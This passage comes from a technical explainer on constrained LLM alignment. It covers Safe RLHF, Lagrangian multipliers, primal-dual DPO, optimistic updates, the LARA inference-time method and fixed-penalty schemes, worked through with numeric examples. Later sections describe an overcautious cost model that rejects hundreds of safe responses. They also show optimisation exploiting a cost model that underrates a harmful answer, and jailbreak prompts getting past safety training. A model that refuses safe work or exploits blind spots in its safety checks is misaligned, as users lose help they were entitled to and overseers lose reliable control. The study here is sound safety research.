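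Ideally, every response would have a cost of at most zero. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) explain in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* that this is hard to achieve with neural networks because the constraint applies to every response the model could give. Dai and colleagues therefore limit the average cost, with an adjustable margin, and alternate between updating the policy on r − λc and updating λ.

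The researchers started from Alpaca-7B, a small model by current standards, and ran the whole process three times with new comparisons. From the second round, they also deliberately searched for prompts that made the model give harmful answers. Human evaluators judged the final model both more helpful and less harmful than Alpaca-7B.

### A dual problem with one variable

The KL penalty gives the best policy for each λ a simple form. For a given prompt, the learner maximises

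E_π[ r(y) − λc(y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Define a reweighted reference model,

π_λ(y) = π_ref(y) exp( (r(y) − λc(y)) / β ) / Z_λ,

where Z_λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r − λc = β log(π_λ/π_ref) + β log Z_λ. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

β log Z_λ − β KL(π ‖ π_λ).

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when π = π_λ. The best policy is therefore the reweighted reference model, and the dual function is

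D(λ) = λd + β E[ log Z_λ ],

averaged over prompts. It has only one variable, however large the language model is.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi et al., 2026) proves that the slope of the dual function, which is d minus the expected cost of the best policy, increases with λ at a rate equal to the average variance of the cost divided by β. Expected cost therefore never rises with λ, and a binary search can find the best λ. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) reports that Huang et al. (2024) used the dual function's closed form to find the multiplier before training the policy.

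Suppose a model can answer a prompt in two ways, with the same numbers as in the two-route robot example. A detailed answer has a reward of 10 and a cost of 0.2, a guarded answer has a reward of 4 and no cost, and the cost limit is 0.1. The reference model gives the detailed answer 45% of the time, and β is 1, so Z_λ = 0.45 e^(10 − 0.2λ) + 0.55 e⁴.

| λ | Probability of the detailed answer | Expected cost | Slope of the dual function |
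|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.997 | 0.199 | −0.099 |
| 20 | 0.858 | 0.172 | −0.072 |
| 29 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.100 | 0.020 | 0.080 |

The policy changes gradually with λ, as it does with entropy regularisation. If the reference model gave both answers equally often, the probabilities would be the same as the robot's. At λ = 30 the two answers score the same, so the model returns to the reference probability of 45%. The best multiplier is slightly lower, at 29, because the KL penalty already discourages moving from 45% to 50%.

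This solves the problem for whole responses, but a language model generates one token at a time. Computing next-token probabilities from π_λ would require summing over every possible continuation. Developers can instead train a network to approximate π_λ or choose among finished responses.

### Training directly on comparisons

Safe RLHF trains a reward model, a cost model and the assistant. Du and colleagues reduce these three models to two by building on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO inverts the reweighting formula to express the reward in terms of the policy that maximises it, so the policy can learn from comparisons without a separate reward model.

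This doesn't work directly for r − λc, because people compare helpfulness and harm separately. Du and colleagues first train a policy π_r on the helpfulness comparisons alone. For the best policy π at a given λ, the difference in cost between two responses is then

c(y) − c(y′) = (β/λ) [ log( π_r(y)/π(y) ) − log( π_r(y′)/π(y′) ) ].

The method trains π so that these differences predict the harm comparisons. In the example, training for reward alone makes the odds of the detailed answer 330 to 1, while the best policy at λ = 29 has even odds. The formula gives log(330)/29 = 0.2, which matches the true cost difference.

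After each round of training, the algorithm asks people whether sampled responses are safe, estimates the average cost from their answers and updates λ. Du and colleagues prove that the loss of return and the excess cost shrink as 1/√K over K rounds, apart from errors due to limited data. The guarantee applies to a policy chosen at random from all K. The error from limited data grows with the square root of the number of possible prompt-response pairs. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, so the bound is too loose to be useful for a real dataset.

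Their experiments use two simpler versions. The first fixes λ at 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the second starts from the model trained at λ = 2 and adjusts λ with an existing cost model. The second version needed less than an hour of extra training and clearly improved the results. Both versions did better than all the other methods on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers. On the Safe RLHF test set, Beaver-v3, a model trained with Safe RLHF, did better than both. The scores came from reward and cost models released with Safe RLHF, which may favour a model trained in the same way.

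### Optimistic updates

Because a developer deploys one model rather than a random choice among K models, Li and colleagues use optimistic updates, which predict the next policy and multiplier before changing them, like the trial step of Ding and colleagues. If the learner can choose any distribution over responses, they prove that the distance from the final policy and multiplier to the optimum shrinks by a constant factor with each update. For neural networks, they prove only that the final policy and multiplier come within a distance of the optimum that depends on the errors in each update.

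Their illustration has two responses, one with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the other with a reward and cost of 0. The cost limit is 0.3. The reference model is already the best policy because it gives the first response with probability 0.3. With β = 0.05 and step sizes of 0.6, ordinary primal-dual updates oscillate, while optimistic ones converge. A linear approximation near the optimum shows that the ordinary method also converges for step sizes below about 0.24 if it updates both variables simultaneously with equal steps.

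Li and colleagues then trained Alpaca-7B with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. They changed log λ in proportion to

2gₜ − gₜ₋₁,

where gₜ is the latest gradient. Adding up these changes gives the running total of the gradients plus the latest one, so the rule is a PI controller for log λ, or PID control without the derivative part. The optimistic version ended with higher reward and better safety scores. However, the researchers deliberately chose large step sizes that made the ordinary method unstable, so the test shows that optimism tolerates poor settings, not that it beats a well-tuned multiplier.

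### Applying the multiplier after training

In July 2026, Chittepu and colleagues proposed LARA, which leaves the language model unchanged. It estimates λ from 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each. In case these prompts differ from those the model receives in use, LARA repeats the estimate on 10,000 random resamples, which takes about two minutes, and uses the 97.5th percentile of the estimates as a cautious value. For each new prompt, the model then writes 20 responses and LARA returns the one with the highest r − λc. Changing the limit requires only a new λ.

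The table shows their results for Llama-3.2-3B, a model with three billion parameters. Costs can be negative because zero separates harmful from safe responses.

| Limit on average cost | λ | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | infeasible | |

As in the previous section, the multiplier grows rapidly as the limit approaches the lowest achievable cost.

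When LARA picks the best of several responses, λ does not correspond exactly to the limit on expected cost, although Chittepu and colleagues state that it does. In the two-answer example with λ = 29, the detailed answer scores 4.2 and the guarded one scores 4, so LARA picks the detailed answer whenever it appears among the 20 responses, which is nearly always. The expected cost is then 0.2, twice the limit. The theorem applies to a random choice weighted by exp((r − λc)/β), not to picking the highest score. The problem is smaller with many different prompts, because the value of λ at which LARA switches answers differs between prompts, and the measured costs in the table did stay within the limits.

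The bound on the error in λ is also very loose. It contains the factor exp(4(R + ΛC)/β), where R and C are the largest reward and cost and Λ is the largest multiplier considered. Even if R + ΛC were only 2 and β were 1, this factor would be about 3,000, and 20 responses per prompt would be far too few.

When separate reward and cost models scored the answers, LARA had the best balance of helpfulness and safety among the methods that don't retrain the model, though Safe RLHF was the best overall. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, changing λ made almost no difference. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models. But the scoring models come from the Safe RLHF project, so they may share errors with LARA's cost model, which was trained on a related dataset.

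### The case for a fixed penalty

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, propose to stop adjusting the multiplier. With a fixed weight w, they maximise

J_R(π) − w max( J_C(π) − d, 0 ).

Unlike the fixed penalty in the first section, this method does not reward reducing cost below the limit. Without the KL penalty, the best policy in the two-answer example gives the detailed answer half the time for every w above 30. An engineer can therefore choose w knowing only an upper bound on the best multiplier.

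Pandit and colleagues prove that the best policy for this objective earns at least as much as the best safe policy, and exceeds the limit by at most ε if w is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible reward. The proof assumes that the best safe policy's return is not negative. If rewards can be as low as −R_max, as the theorem allows, w may have to be twice as large.

The theorem applies to the exact optimum, which training may not reach. During training, the penalty gradient has its full weight w when the measured cost is above the limit and is zero when it is below. This is equivalent to a multiplier that jumps between 0 and w, so the policy can still oscillate around the limit.

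In one test, a fixed weight of 30 kept every response within the limit, according to the cost model, but made many responses less helpful. With a weight that varied between 3 and 10, the model still gave many unsafe answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's safety training. The weights differed in size as well as in whether they changed, so the test does not show that fixing the weight helped.

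Human evaluators also compared the method with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts. Counting each tie as half a win, they preferred the new method 54% of the time for helpfulness and 59% for harmlessness. Pandit and colleagues used the new method with a new cost model, and they leave separating the effects of the two to future work.

### Rare harms and wrong costs

The main objection to these methods is that a limit on average cost permits rare severe harms. Costs learned from comparisons make this worse. A cost difference of 5 already means that people would judge one response more harmful 99.3% of the time, so a catastrophic answer may score only slightly higher than a bad one. Safe answers with negative costs can also offset the catastrophic answer's cost. The Llama model above has an average cost of −3.5 without any penalty, and one answer with a cost of 10 in every 1,000 responses would raise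 that average by only about 0.01.

Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge this and point to two of their earlier methods, one that replaces the limit on the average with a high-confidence safety guarantee and one that constrains the whole distribution of costs. Pandit and colleagues keep the limit on the average during training because they expect a limit on the worst response to make training brittle. When the model is in use, they generate several responses, apply the penalty to each separately, and choose the best. If at least one candidate is within the limit and w is large enough, the chosen response exceeds the limit by at most ε. With ten candidates, they report over 90% safe responses, compared with 60% for Safe RLHF.

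All of these guarantees concern the learned cost, which can be wrong. Pandit and colleagues took 1,000 responses from Safe RLHF and had experts check the ones that each cost model classified as safe.

| Cost model | Classified as safe | Judged safe by experts | Judged unsafe by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 94 | 86 | 8 |
| Pandit and colleagues | 786 | 714 | 72 |

The Safe RLHF cost model rejected hundreds of safe responses. The new model rejected far fewer responses, but about 9% of those that each model accepted were unsafe.

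Pandit and colleagues attribute the cost model's excessive caution to the comparisons. They say a safe response's cost can rise above zero if people often rank it as more harmful than another safe response. Their new model learns only from labels that mark responses as safe or unsafe. Their example has twice as many comparisons as safety labels, but the published Safe RLHF loss includes the labels of both responses in every comparison. With equal numbers of comparisons and labels, the cost would be −0.45, which is still safe. The expert judgements are strong evidence that the cost model is too cautious, but the proposed explanation is not well supported.

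Underestimating a cost is more dangerous than overestimating it, because optimisation favours responses with that error. Suppose the reference model also gives a third answer once in 1,000 times, with a reward of 10 and a true cost of 1, but the cost model scores its cost as 0. λ settles at about 26, which brings the average cost under the cost model to 0.1. The trained model then gives the third answer 21% of the time, and the true average cost is 0.31.

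Raising the multiplier makes this worse, because the penalty applies only to costs that the cost model detects. At λ = 40, the model gives the third answer 40% of the time. A stronger tie to the reference model helps: with β = 2 and λ readjusted to meet the limit, the share falls to about 2%, though the average reward also falls from 8.3 to 7.1. To correct the cost itself, someone has to find such answers and label them, as researchers tried to do by attacking the model between rounds of Safe RLHF.
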